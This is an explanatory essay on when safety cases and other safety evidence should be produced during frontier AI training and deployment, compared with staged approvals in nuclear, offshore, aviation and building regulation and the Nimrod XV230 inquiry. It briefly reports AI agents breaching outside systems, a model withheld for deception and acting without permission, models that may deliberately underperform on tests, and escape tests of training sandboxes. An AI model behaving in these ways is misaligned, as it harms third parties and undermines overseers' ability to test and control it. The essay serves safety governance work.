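# When safety cases and other safety evidence should be produced in AI development

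## What a safety case is and where it can fall in AI development

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have also proposed them for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

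A developer cannot finish a safety case before starting a large training run, because some of the evidence has to come from tests on the trained model. But before the run starts, the developer can write a plan for the argument, gather the evidence that does not depend on the new model, and run test attacks on the computing environment meant to contain the model during training. The developer may also have policies and completed checklists, which a hurried reviewer could mistake for this work.

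### The argument, the plan and the record

*Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular application and environment. The definition comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. AISI applies the term to training as well as deployment, so a safety case does not have to be produced at release.

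*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which all of this holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator then uses it to make a decision. A list of completed tests is not yet a safety case, because someone still has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

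That requirement separates a safety case from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. The two can overlap. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards, and a developer might argue in its safety case that its model stays below all of them. Buhl and colleagues hold that this argument shows only that the company followed its own policy, and that the company must also show why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

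Compliance evidence is the set of records showing that a developer met a rule or commitment, and it may or may not show that the system is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its processes apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A regulator could use such a document to check that the required processes exist, but would need an argument about a particular model to judge whether that model is safe.

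An assurance plan states in advance which safety claims the developer will make, what evidence it will gather for them, when, and who decides. Buhl and colleagues do not use the term, but they similarly advise developers to sketch the safety case and begin collecting documentation while still planning a training run. An assurance plan adds dates and decision-makers to that sketch.

An example adapted from one in their paper, with invented dates, shows how the documents differ. Suppose a developer schedules pretraining for March to June 2027, further training for July to September, use by its own staff from November and release in December. The top claim of its safety case is that the model, offered to the public through a monitored online service, does not pose an unacceptable risk of enabling a catastrophic cyber-attack. Buhl and colleagues' sketch defines unacceptable risk as at least a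 one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Two sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|
| A model below a certain level of hacking ability cannot cause the harm | A study of the routes to harm; expert judgement on where the level lies | January 2027 |
| This model stays below that level, with a margin for later improvement | A forecast of what better tools and extra training could add | January 2027, from earlier models; revised in October |
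| | Tests on saved copies of the unfinished model | April 2027, provisional |
| | Tests on the finished model; a report from outside testers who tried to make it misbehave | October 2027 |

With a responsible person and a decision-maker added to each row, the table is an assurance plan. The developer could write it in January but could not complete the safety case before October. A log entry showing that the developer ran the October tests on schedule is compliance evidence, and it would be accurate even if the tests were far too easy.

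The order of the rows matters too. Experts who set the danger level in January do not yet know the model's score. If the developer waits until October to set the level, it can place it just above that score, and a reader of the finished document may be unable to tell.

### The life of a frontier model

OpenAI divides development into three stages: research, in which it trains and tests models inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Such a review is a hold point if development may not continue until someone with the power to refuse has accepted specified evidence. The three stages are rather coarse for scheduling evidence, because the research stage alone contains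 choices that differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse.

The first of these choices is whether to train the model at all, and on what budget. At this point the developer knows the intended design, the data, the amount of computing and how earlier models behaved, but can only extrapolate the new model's abilities. The model can't harm anyone yet because it doesn't exist, and nearly everything about it, including the architecture, can still be changed with some extra planning time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written from a safety engineering perspective, suggests that management could use this moment to weigh a design that performs better but obscures the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that people and monitoring software can read.

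Pretraining comes next. In this first and usually largest training stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. Abilities start to appear, and the developer can measure some of them, but the choice of data has already determined much of what the model will know. Feakins and colleagues trace a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to its pretraining data, and they doubt that developers can remove all such material from so large a dataset. Filtering the data is cheap before the run. Afterwards the developer must either pay for pretraining again or rely on guardrails and on training the model to refuse, which Feakins and colleagues consider imperfect. Outsiders face little direct danger as long as the model has no tools and no users. The main risk is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

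In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, often while using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At this stage, developers learn how the model behaves as well as what it knows, for example whether it cheats or exceeds its instructions. They can change the tasks and the scoring, or go back to an earlier copy and run the stage again. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to push ahead without permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs, so it could keep the results of pretraining and redo the later training.

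A model with tools can harm outsiders at this stage, well before release, because it can act on other people's computers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hacked an Australian government website. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI restructured its internal research systems and concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. If the first safety argument were due only at release, it would therefore miss a period in which third parties have already been harmed.

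Throughout pretraining and RL, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Testing them is the only way to examine the new model directly before training ends, and outside reviewers can do it too. ITPro describes agreements that give four organisations access to OpenAI's internal resources, including checkpoints and training data, according to what each assessment needs. A checkpoint test covers only the copy tested, and further training can add an ability or habit that the test did not find. A good result therefore needs a safety margin and an expiry date.

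Once staff use the model for real work, the developer learns how it behaves on long, untidy tasks that no test designer thought of. The developer can still easily change access, tools and monitoring, since no customer depends on the model. But the developer's own code and data are now at risk, along with anyone the model can reach through them. Release extends the risk to users and the people they affect. Users also try things that testers did not, which gives the developer information it could not have had earlier. After release, the developer can still tighten filters or restrict accounts on a service it runs, but it cannot recall published weights.

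Updates to a released model reopen questions that seemed settled at release. In their example, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software built around a model), and they limit additional training to a share of the pretraining computation. If either limit is exceeded, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Such limits are triggers, meaning events or dates that make a piece of evidence due. The discovery of a new way around the safeguards can also be a trigger. Most writing on AI safety cases does not cover anything later, but Feakins and colleagues follow older industries in extending the safety case to decommissioning. For a model, that would mean deciding who keeps the weights and checking whether any product still relies on them. By then the developer knows how the model has performed in use but has no influence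 over copies that others hold.

### Shaping a system or judging it

If a developer starts the safety case while the data, training method and planned use are still open, it can change them when it cannot say how it would support a claim. A developer that writes the safety case after training can only assess the model it already has. Its practical options are then to accept the model, add outer safeguards, restrict its use or send it back for changes.

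Feakins and colleagues argue that the literature on frontier AI has mostly pursued the judging kind of safety case. They say researchers present a model as safe because its developer did not find problems at the point of deployment. They contrast this with aircraft engines, where the argument for safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are one part of the support. They want a through-life safety case, begun at the start of development and kept current until the system is retired.

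The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who take deployment as their main example but also recommend building the case gradually from the design stage, so that safety is not added at the end. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to divide the argument. Hilton and colleagues, writing about open problems in the field, propose components such as a separate pretraining safety case, and Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that depend on one another. Their objection is reasonable, because what a developer leaves in the pretraining data determines what it must suppress later. But someone who has to approve an RL run on a given day needs a document they can accept or refuse that day. One continuous safety case with a dated version for each decision would probably meet both needs, provided that each version keeps the unresolved problems of the one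 before.

It is uncertain how much a shaping case would reduce harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The argument for starting early rests more on the cost of changing a model late than on measured results.

### How far the method has come

Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model at any stage. In 2024 AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for severe risks such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities, but it thought full safety cases impossible for much more advanced models. In a later, undated post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI write that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", a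 sentence still in a copy of the page from September 2026. The basic problems they list are that researchers do not know how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument or how far test results generalise, and that a future model might deliberately underperform when tested.

AISI has also been more hopeful. When it announced a template for such arguments, it said that people can write safety cases for current systems by combining existing techniques. It called the work a proof of concept covering only some of the relevant arguments, so the two positions are compatible. A developer can write part of a safety case now and should label it as partial. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes a similar position. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues and treats full safety cases as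 an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

The immaturity of the method is a poor reason to delay writing safety cases. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start now, partly because the method will not improve otherwise, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on the early cases. They also argue that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until they can make an adequate safety case for it, which makes a gap in the case a reason not to deploy.

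The type of argument also affects when a safety case can be produced. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue inability, meaning that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The decisive evidence for an inability argument comes from the trained model, so it arrives late. As models cross dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Developers can gather some evidence about safeguards before a training run begins. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest existing models try to break out of its training environment. A new model may be better at escaping than the models used in the test, so the developer has to repeat it with checkpoints as training proceeds.

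## When nuclear, offshore, aviation and other regulators ask for the safety case

Like AI developers, nuclear operators cannot complete a safety case before they build, because some of the evidence has to come from tests on the finished plant. Regulators in nuclear power and several other industries therefore ask for the safety case in stages. An operator first justifies building the plant, then testing it, then running it, and at most of these stages someone outside the company can refuse permission to proceed.

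### UK nuclear licensing

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Condition 14 in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) requires licensees to arrange for safety cases covering design, construction, manufacture, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, describes what a typical case contains at each stage. The guide's stages are examples, and an operator may merge or subdivide them.

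During early design, the operator writes a preliminary safety report that identifies the main hazards over the plant's whole life, sets the safety criteria and outlines how the plant is likely to meet them. ONR describes a safety case at this point as mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles. It sometimes assesses a new reactor design at this level before licensing anyone to build it.

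According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), getting a site licence depends mainly on showing that the applicant can manage nuclear safety and that the site suits the installation. The applicant does not yet need a pre-construction safety report. ONR sees an advantage in granting the licence early, because the applicant then develops the rest of its safety case under licence conditions.

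The pre-construction safety report is due before the start of construction that matters for nuclear safety. That construction typically starts with the first structural concrete for the buildings around the reactor, not with clearing the ground. ONR sets the deadline there because a mistake in the concrete could affect safety years later, when the plant is running. The operator has to show that the detailed design meets the safety objectives and that the plant will be able to operate safely over its lifetime, and has to state what confirmatory work remains.

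During commissioning, when the plant is tested, the operator must show that the plant as built meets the criteria and that earlier assumptions still hold. It must also list anything it cannot demonstrate before the next stage and justify going ahead without demonstrating it. Condition 21 allows the licensee to run the plant for commissioning, but before any other operation the licensee must consider the test reports and a safety case that covers the modifications made since construction began.

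ONR typically places hold points before the first structural concrete, before commissioning (including the arrival of nuclear fuel) and before operation starts. Under condition 19, ONR can require its consent between stages of construction and can order the licensee to halt at any time. ONR's *LC19*, an inspection guide from March 2026, explains that most permissions in practice rely on hold points written into the licensee's own arrangements. The guide prints a paragraph about periodic review in place of the handbook's paragraph on the power to require consent. But it later refers to consent under the same paragraph, so the handbook's wording is very probably in force.

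Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, passed one of these points in late 2021. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR had agreed to let work move from mainly civil construction to installing mechanical and electrical components. The operator did not need a new licence.

When ONR finds shortfalls in a licence application, it explains them and gives the applicant a chance to correct them. If the shortfalls remain, the Chief Nuclear Inspector can reject the application in writing, with reasons. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review its process, seek judicial review or submit a revised application. If ONR refuses permission at a later hold point, the licensee stays at the current stage. The conditions on construction and commissioning set no minimum number of days between submitting a report and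 starting the next stage.

The timing is more definite once the plant is running. ONR expects a full review of the safety case at least every ten years, with the first review of a civil reactor within ten years of fuel loading. Typically, the operator has a plan ready about two years before submitting the review, and ONR confirms its view about a year afterwards.

These arrangements may change. A UK government task force recommended wide-ranging reforms in November 2025, and the government has since promised to apply safety standards proportionately, taking cost into account.

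### How the other regimes compare

The table compares UK nuclear licensing with five other regimes. For those five, it gives the rules as they stood in 2025. The American rules in particular may have changed since, because a May 2025 executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations within 18 months.

| Regime | What is due, and before which step | How long before | Who may refuse | What happens on refusal |
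|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear: licence | Site justification and proof of a capable organisation, before the licence | No fixed period | ONR | No licence; the applicant may revise and reapply |
| UK nuclear: construction | Pre-construction safety report, before the first structural concrete | No fixed period | ONR | The stage may not start; ONR can also halt work under way |
| UK nuclear: commissioning and operation | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety reports, before fuel arrives and before operation | No fixed period | ONR | The licensee may not pass the hold point |
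| US nuclear: construction permit | Preliminary safety analysis report, before construction | No fixed period | NRC | No construction |
| US nuclear: operating licence | Final safety analysis report, before operation | No fixed period | NRC | No operation, even if the plant is complete |
| UK offshore production installations | Design notification, during design | Early enough to act on the regulator's comments | Nobody; the regulator comments | The operator must take the comments into account |
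| | Safety case, before operation | At least six months, unless the regulator allows less | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), jointly with the offshore environmental regulator | The installation may not operate |
| UK major-hazard sites (upper tier) | Safety reports, before construction and again before operation | "A reasonable period"; usually three to six months | HSE, jointly with an environment agency | The operator must wait for the regulators' conclusions; they must prohibit operation if precautions are seriously deficient |
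| Aviation software | Plan for certification, normally before coding; a closing summary, before approval | No fixed period | The aviation authority | The developer answers the objections or continues at its own risk; no approval for use in aircraft |
| High-rise housing in England | Application for building control approval, before construction | 12 weeks for the regulator to decide on a new building | Building Safety Regulator | Construction may not start |
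| | Application for a completion certificate, before occupation | Eight weeks for the regulator to decide | Building Safety Regulator | Residents may not move in |

The American nuclear construction permit is useful for thinking about AI because Part 50 of the NRC's regulations explicitly allows construction to begin while safety questions remain open. The applicant must describe the features that still need research and set out a programme to do it, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that those questions will be resolved by the time construction ends. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant has specifically asked for that approval.

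Critics attacked this two-step system early on. In *Power Reactor Development Company v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld a permit for a reactor near Detroit whose safety questions were still unresolved. Justice Douglas argued in dissent that once a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum favours the applicant over the public, and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that cannot be used. The majority's reading of the law does not resolve that practical concern.

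The NRC later added a second route, under Part 52, which combines construction and operation in one licence. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will perform, with acceptance criteria for each, so everyone knows the criteria before construction produces any results. The company must give the NRC at least 270 days' notice of its planned fuel loading, and it may not begin operation until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

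Britain regulates offshore and onshore hazards differently, although the documents it requires look alike in a schedule. An offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case. The operator of a chemical plant holding large quantities of dangerous substances needs only the regulators' conclusions on its report, not their acceptance. The stronger control over the plant is the regulators' duty to prohibit its operation if its precautions are seriously deficient.

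Most developers of aviation software follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European authorities recognise. The developer writes a plan stating how severe a software failure could be, how it will develop and check the code, and which records it will keep. It submits the plan early, while changes are still manageable, and seeks the authority's agreement. The standard does not prohibit coding before the authority agrees, but a developer that does so may find that its records are not good enough. At the end, the developer writes a summary comparing what it did with what it had planned.

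The plan for certification is close to a pure assurance plan. Its limitation is that it mostly covers the development process. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, notes that engineers usually regard arguments from a good process as weaker than arguments about the product. Aviation can rely on process because the aircraft's design already shows what could happen if a given piece of software failed.

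High-rise housing in England shows that a document's name is a poor guide to when it is due. The safety case report is due only as soon as reasonably practicable after people occupy the building. The controls that can stop a project are the approval before construction and the certificate before occupation. Both depend on having enough reviewers. In 2025 many decisions took far longer than the 12 weeks allowed, and the affected projects could not start.

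### Kelly's three safety cases

Kelly describes a general pattern for such staging, taken from British defence standards of the 1990s. A developer issues a preliminary safety case once it has defined and reviewed the system's requirements, an interim one after the initial design and some early validation, and an operational one just before the system enters service. *Building a preliminary safety case*, an aerospace example that draws on the same standard, gives three as the minimum. Kelly cites the Sizewell B nuclear power station as an example of a longer sequence. Its operator presented safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before exporting it to the grid.

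By the time of the preliminary safety case, the team has written a safety plan and identified the standards that apply. It has also searched the top-level design for hazards, estimated the risk of each and set targets such as tolerable failure rates. It does not yet have a detailed design to analyse or test. Kelly argues that a safety case is still useful at this stage because it fixes the scope, lists the known hazards and commits the project to a way of arguing for safety. The customer or regulator can then agree to that approach, at least informally, or object while the design can still change.

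All three versions use much the same headings, but the content under them changes. In the preliminary version, the section on risk reduction explains how the team plans to tackle each hazard, and the section on testing describes the evidence the team plans to gather. The conclusions are also provisional, giving the team's reasons for believing that the system will be safe. The interim version adds what the team has learned from the detailed design. The operational version is based on the system as built and tested, and includes complete evidence that it meets its requirements. Kelly expects the list of hazards and their risk ratings to change between versions, but expects the account of who is responsible for safety to stay fairly stable.

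He illustrates the preliminary stage with a new braking system for cars. The team plans to argue that it has dealt with the hazards, that the brakes comply with the law, safety standards and best practice, and that they improve on existing brakes. Several things are still missing, including a baseline for that comparison.

Kelly does not take the example further, but it is easy to continue. Suppose the team names sudden loss of braking as a hazard, sets a tolerable failure rate and promises a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of component failures that could cause the loss. By the interim stage, the team has a design and can do the analysis. It finds that the result depends heavily on one valve, for which it has only the manufacturer's estimate. The team should state this in the interim safety case and include a schedule for testing the valve. In the operational version,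 the test results replace the estimate. If they are worse, the team has to change the design or the claim.

The method depends on tracking each promise until evidence replaces it. ONR expects an operator to resolve the issues left over from one stage before starting the next, or to justify proceeding and give a plan for resolving them. Its guide lists putting off easily solved problems to an action plan with uncertain dates as one sign of a poor safety case. The guide also reprints the failings that an inquiry found in the safety case for the Nimrod military aircraft.

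### Mapping the stages onto AI training

The start of a large training run is the natural counterpart of pouring the first structural concrete. In both cases the developer commits a great deal of money, and choices that were cheap to change become expensive to change. Buhl and colleagues name starting a training run as a decision that a safety case could inform.

On this mapping, the preliminary safety case is due before pretraining. The interim one is due at checkpoints and again before reinforcement learning. The operational one is due before employees use the model for real work, with a further version before release. As a counterpart to the site licence, a reviewer could assess the developer's organisation and the security of its computing site before any particular run, and afterwards look only at what had changed.

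The mapping fits poorly on when the hazard appears. A half-built reactor has no fuel, so it cannot cause a nuclear accident. It becomes a nuclear hazard when fuel arrives, and because the operator chooses that day, ONR can set a hold point before it. A model gains its abilities gradually during training, and the developer finds out about them when it tests a checkpoint. If approvals were due only before training and before release, a model could become hazardous during training without the developer noticing.

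The comparison partly holds, because a model in pretraining, on a sealed network and without tools, is fairly close to a reactor without fuel. The model becomes able to harm outsiders directly when the developer connects it to tools, the internet or employees' accounts. The developer controls those connections and can place a hold point before each one, much as ONR does with fuel.

Theft fits the reactor comparison less well, because an unfuelled reactor contains nothing radioactive to steal, whereas the weights of a partly trained model contain whatever abilities it has learned so far. The developer needs to secure the weights before it saves the first checkpoint worth stealing. Since it cannot know in advance which one that will be, security has to be in place when the training run begins.

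ONR wants an operator to show how it will control hazards "before any associated risks materially exist". The same principle applies to AI, but it is harder to tell when the risks will begin. A nuclear operator can get the date from a delivery schedule, while an AI developer has to forecast when a dangerous ability might appear and have controls ready by the early end of the forecast range.

Commissioning is a closer parallel than construction. The operator of a nuclear plant may need a separate safety case for active commissioning, because tests with nuclear material on site can be dangerous. Some tests on AI models can be dangerous too. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers may give it hacking tools and ask it to try. Before they start, they need good reason to believe that the test environment will contain the model.

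### Building without a specification

A nuclear engineer can calculate from a reactor's design how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops. The pre-construction safety report relies on such calculations, and tests during commissioning check them. If a test result differs from the calculation, either the plant or the calculation is wrong, and the operator has to find out which.

An AI developer also has a specification, which covers the model's architecture, data and computing budget. The developer cannot calculate from it whether the model will be able to help make a pathogen or deceive its testers. Forecasts from earlier models only narrow the range of likely capabilities. A record that the training run followed its plan is useful, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than a record that builders followed a reactor's drawings.

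The central claim of a pre-construction report is that the system as designed will be safe to operate. A developer therefore cannot credibly make an equivalent claim before frontier training. It can make the smaller claim that the training run is safe to conduct up to a stated point. To support this, it would argue that the containment should hold against the most capable model within the forecast range, and that the run will stop if a checkpoint exceeds a stated limit. This argument would fail if the forecast were badly wrong. Frequent tests reduce that risk because they limit how far the model can drift from the forecast before someone notices.

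The NRC's acceptance criteria fit this smaller claim well. A developer can set its tests and pass marks before training, when nobody knows the scores. But nuclear engineers have a good idea of how reactors fail and can list most of the tests that matter, while an AI developer may leave out a test for an ability that nobody foresaw. A model may also deliberately underperform on the listed tests. The list should therefore be a minimum, and the reviewer needs the power to add tests during the training run.

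How to apply the NRC's rule on open research questions is less clear. A strict reading could rule out frontier training altogether, because researchers do not yet know, for instance, how far test results generalise, and no research programme is certain to settle that during a run of a few months. But a looser reading would let developers carry on with any problem unresolved, as long as they wrote it down.

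A workable compromise would let a developer leave a question open until it reaches the step that depends on the answer. For example, a developer could begin pretraining without knowing whether its monitoring will catch a deceptive model, but could not give the model internet access until it knew. It should also say in advance what it will do if it never finds out.

Justice Douglas's worry about momentum also applies to AI companies, because a finished model is a large investment that rivals may soon overtake. But training is easier to undo than construction, because a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Early approval therefore matters most for choices that going back to a checkpoint cannot reverse, such as what goes into the pretraining data, and less for the details of reinforcement learning.

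### What carries over

The fixed deadlines would suit AI development poorly. Six months' notice is reasonable for an offshore installation that takes years to build, but a 12-week review in the middle of a four-month pretraining run would lengthen the run by more than half, and developers would press for exemptions. The reviewer could do most of the work beforehand by examining the plan and agreeing the pass marks, then at a checkpoint mainly check whether the results meet them. Reviewers would still have to be available on the day, and the delays in English high-rise approvals suggest that this requirement is easy to underestimate.

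Separate permissions for building, testing and using a system would also suit AI, because they do not depend on when the hazard appears or how well anyone can predict it. A developer that has permission to train a model should still have to justify giving it tools, and then letting employees rely on it. The NRC's construction permit is a good precedent because it allows building to start without treating the design as safe.

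Nuclear regulation's control over design changes also transfers to AI. Under licence condition 20, a nuclear licensee must classify design changes made during construction by their importance for safety, and ONR can require its consent before the licensee makes them. An AI developer could likewise decide before a run which changes its engineers may make freely and which need a new decision. Engineers might be free to adjust the learning rate, for example, but need a new decision to add a new source of biology data or live internet access. This control matters more when nobody can predict the model's abilities, because the approved forecast was based on a particular training recipe.

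A hold point also needs a default for when the decision is late. At a nuclear hold point, the licensee waits until ONR consents, so a late decision delays the project. A training run continues unless someone stops it, so a late decision could easily amount to permission. The developer can prevent this by setting the run to pause at the agreed checkpoint until the named decision-maker releases it. That person should also be able to stop the run between checkpoints, as ONR can stop work between hold points.

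In most of these regimes, the person with the power to refuse works for a public authority. AI developers that lack such a regulator could still borrow from ONR's condition 13, which requires each licensee to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The committee only advises, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. An AI company could commit to giving an outside body the same notice, so that its managers could not quietly overrule their own safety reviewers.

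## What goes wrong when the safety case is written after the system

Staged approval assumes that the operator writes the safety case during the system's development. When the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, had been in service for almost 33 years, so its safety case had to start from a finished aircraft and old records. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

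### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when fuel met a hot duct in the lower fuselage and ignited. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic suppression system covered that part of the aircraft.

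According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the danger came from three design flaws introduced over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. There were also warnings, including a burst duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

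BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and an MOD project team carried out the third. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

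Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that claim, but it is easy to believe because the hazard was already on the list.

The safety case was started late, but the organisation was also under severe strain, which *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The MOD's logistics organisation then had to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft flying beyond its planned retirement. A team under that much pressure might have produced a poor safety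 case for a new aircraft too.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one concise document, kept current throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single risk register. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and the old name encouraged people to assume safety.

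The MOD did not adopt the new name. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* keeps the term "safety case" and the definition from Defence Standard 00-56 that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

### Why a late start weakens the argument

People who write a safety case for a system already in use may assume from the start that it is safe. Those involved with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft widely assumed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But it had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time, and the RAF had used it more heavily since the late 1990s, so much of its record came from before these changes.

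A reviewer can detect this problem by checking whether unfavourable findings affected the conclusion. If many hazards were still open at sign-off and the conclusion is the same as it would have been if all of them were closed, it probably did not come from the evidence. An AI developer would show the same sign if it announced a release date, got test results it could not explain and published its planned safety statement anyway.

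Changing the system also costs more once it exists. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recommended Kelly's list of seven traps for safety case authors. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known weakness so that the developer can avoid a redesign. Audits by the Military Aviation Authority found that people often understood safety cases poorly while the MOD was acquiring aircraft and bringing them into service. Later measures to manage the risks often restricted how the armed forces could use the aircraft.

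One sign that a safety case was written after the system is that its remedies are all warnings, procedures, restrictions and revised risk ratings. The equivalent for an AI model would be a safety case that relies on filters and account limits and never mentions changing the data or the training. Outer safeguards may still be the right choice, but the reviewer should ask whether anyone considered retraining the model and, if so, why they rejected it.

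The Nimrod is weaker evidence on this point. According to the summary, carelessness and complacency were to blame for the decision to call H73 tolerable, and it does not describe anyone weighing the cost of a redesign. Nobody had assessed the hazard properly, so cost may never have come up.

People who write a safety case late may also not know why earlier engineers made the choices they did. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military equipment often amounted to "archaeology", a search through decades-old design and compliance documents. Some of the analysis a safety case needs may never have been done. AAPWG, a UK working group on ageing military aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before engineers routinely analysed how systems installed close together could endanger one another, as when fuel leaks near a hot pipe. What an operator can do about such hazards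 now depends partly on how much design information survives.

The company that wrote the Nimrod's safety case was descended from the aircraft's manufacturers, so it should have been well placed to find the old drawings, but it knew less about how the RAF used the aircraft. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A reviewer should be suspicious if the evidence describes the system as its designers intended it and nobody who operates it has contributed. An AI developer could create the same gap in knowledge within months if it doesn't record which data it removed before pretraining or why it changed a reward during reinforcement learning.

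If a system already exists without a safety case, a late one is the only option. Haddon-Cave shared the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that trying to "reverse engineer" the missing original is counterproductive. They advised identifying the hazards, examining the existing controls and saying where the system needs further work. They also advised claiming only that the risks are controlled, since no system is absolutely safe. For new equipment, the Ministry of Defence now asks in its guidance for an outline safety case at the concept stage.

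### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases more generally. In her best-known critique, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper that other researchers date to 2011, she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons it is safe, and may not look as hard for ways it could fail.

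The bias may also spread to the reviewer. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as arguing that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when it ought to be trying to prove them wrong. Another message from the same month, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, summarised her as claiming that reviewers are more likely to call an unsafe system safe under a safety-case regime than under one that requires specific precautions during development and checks them off.

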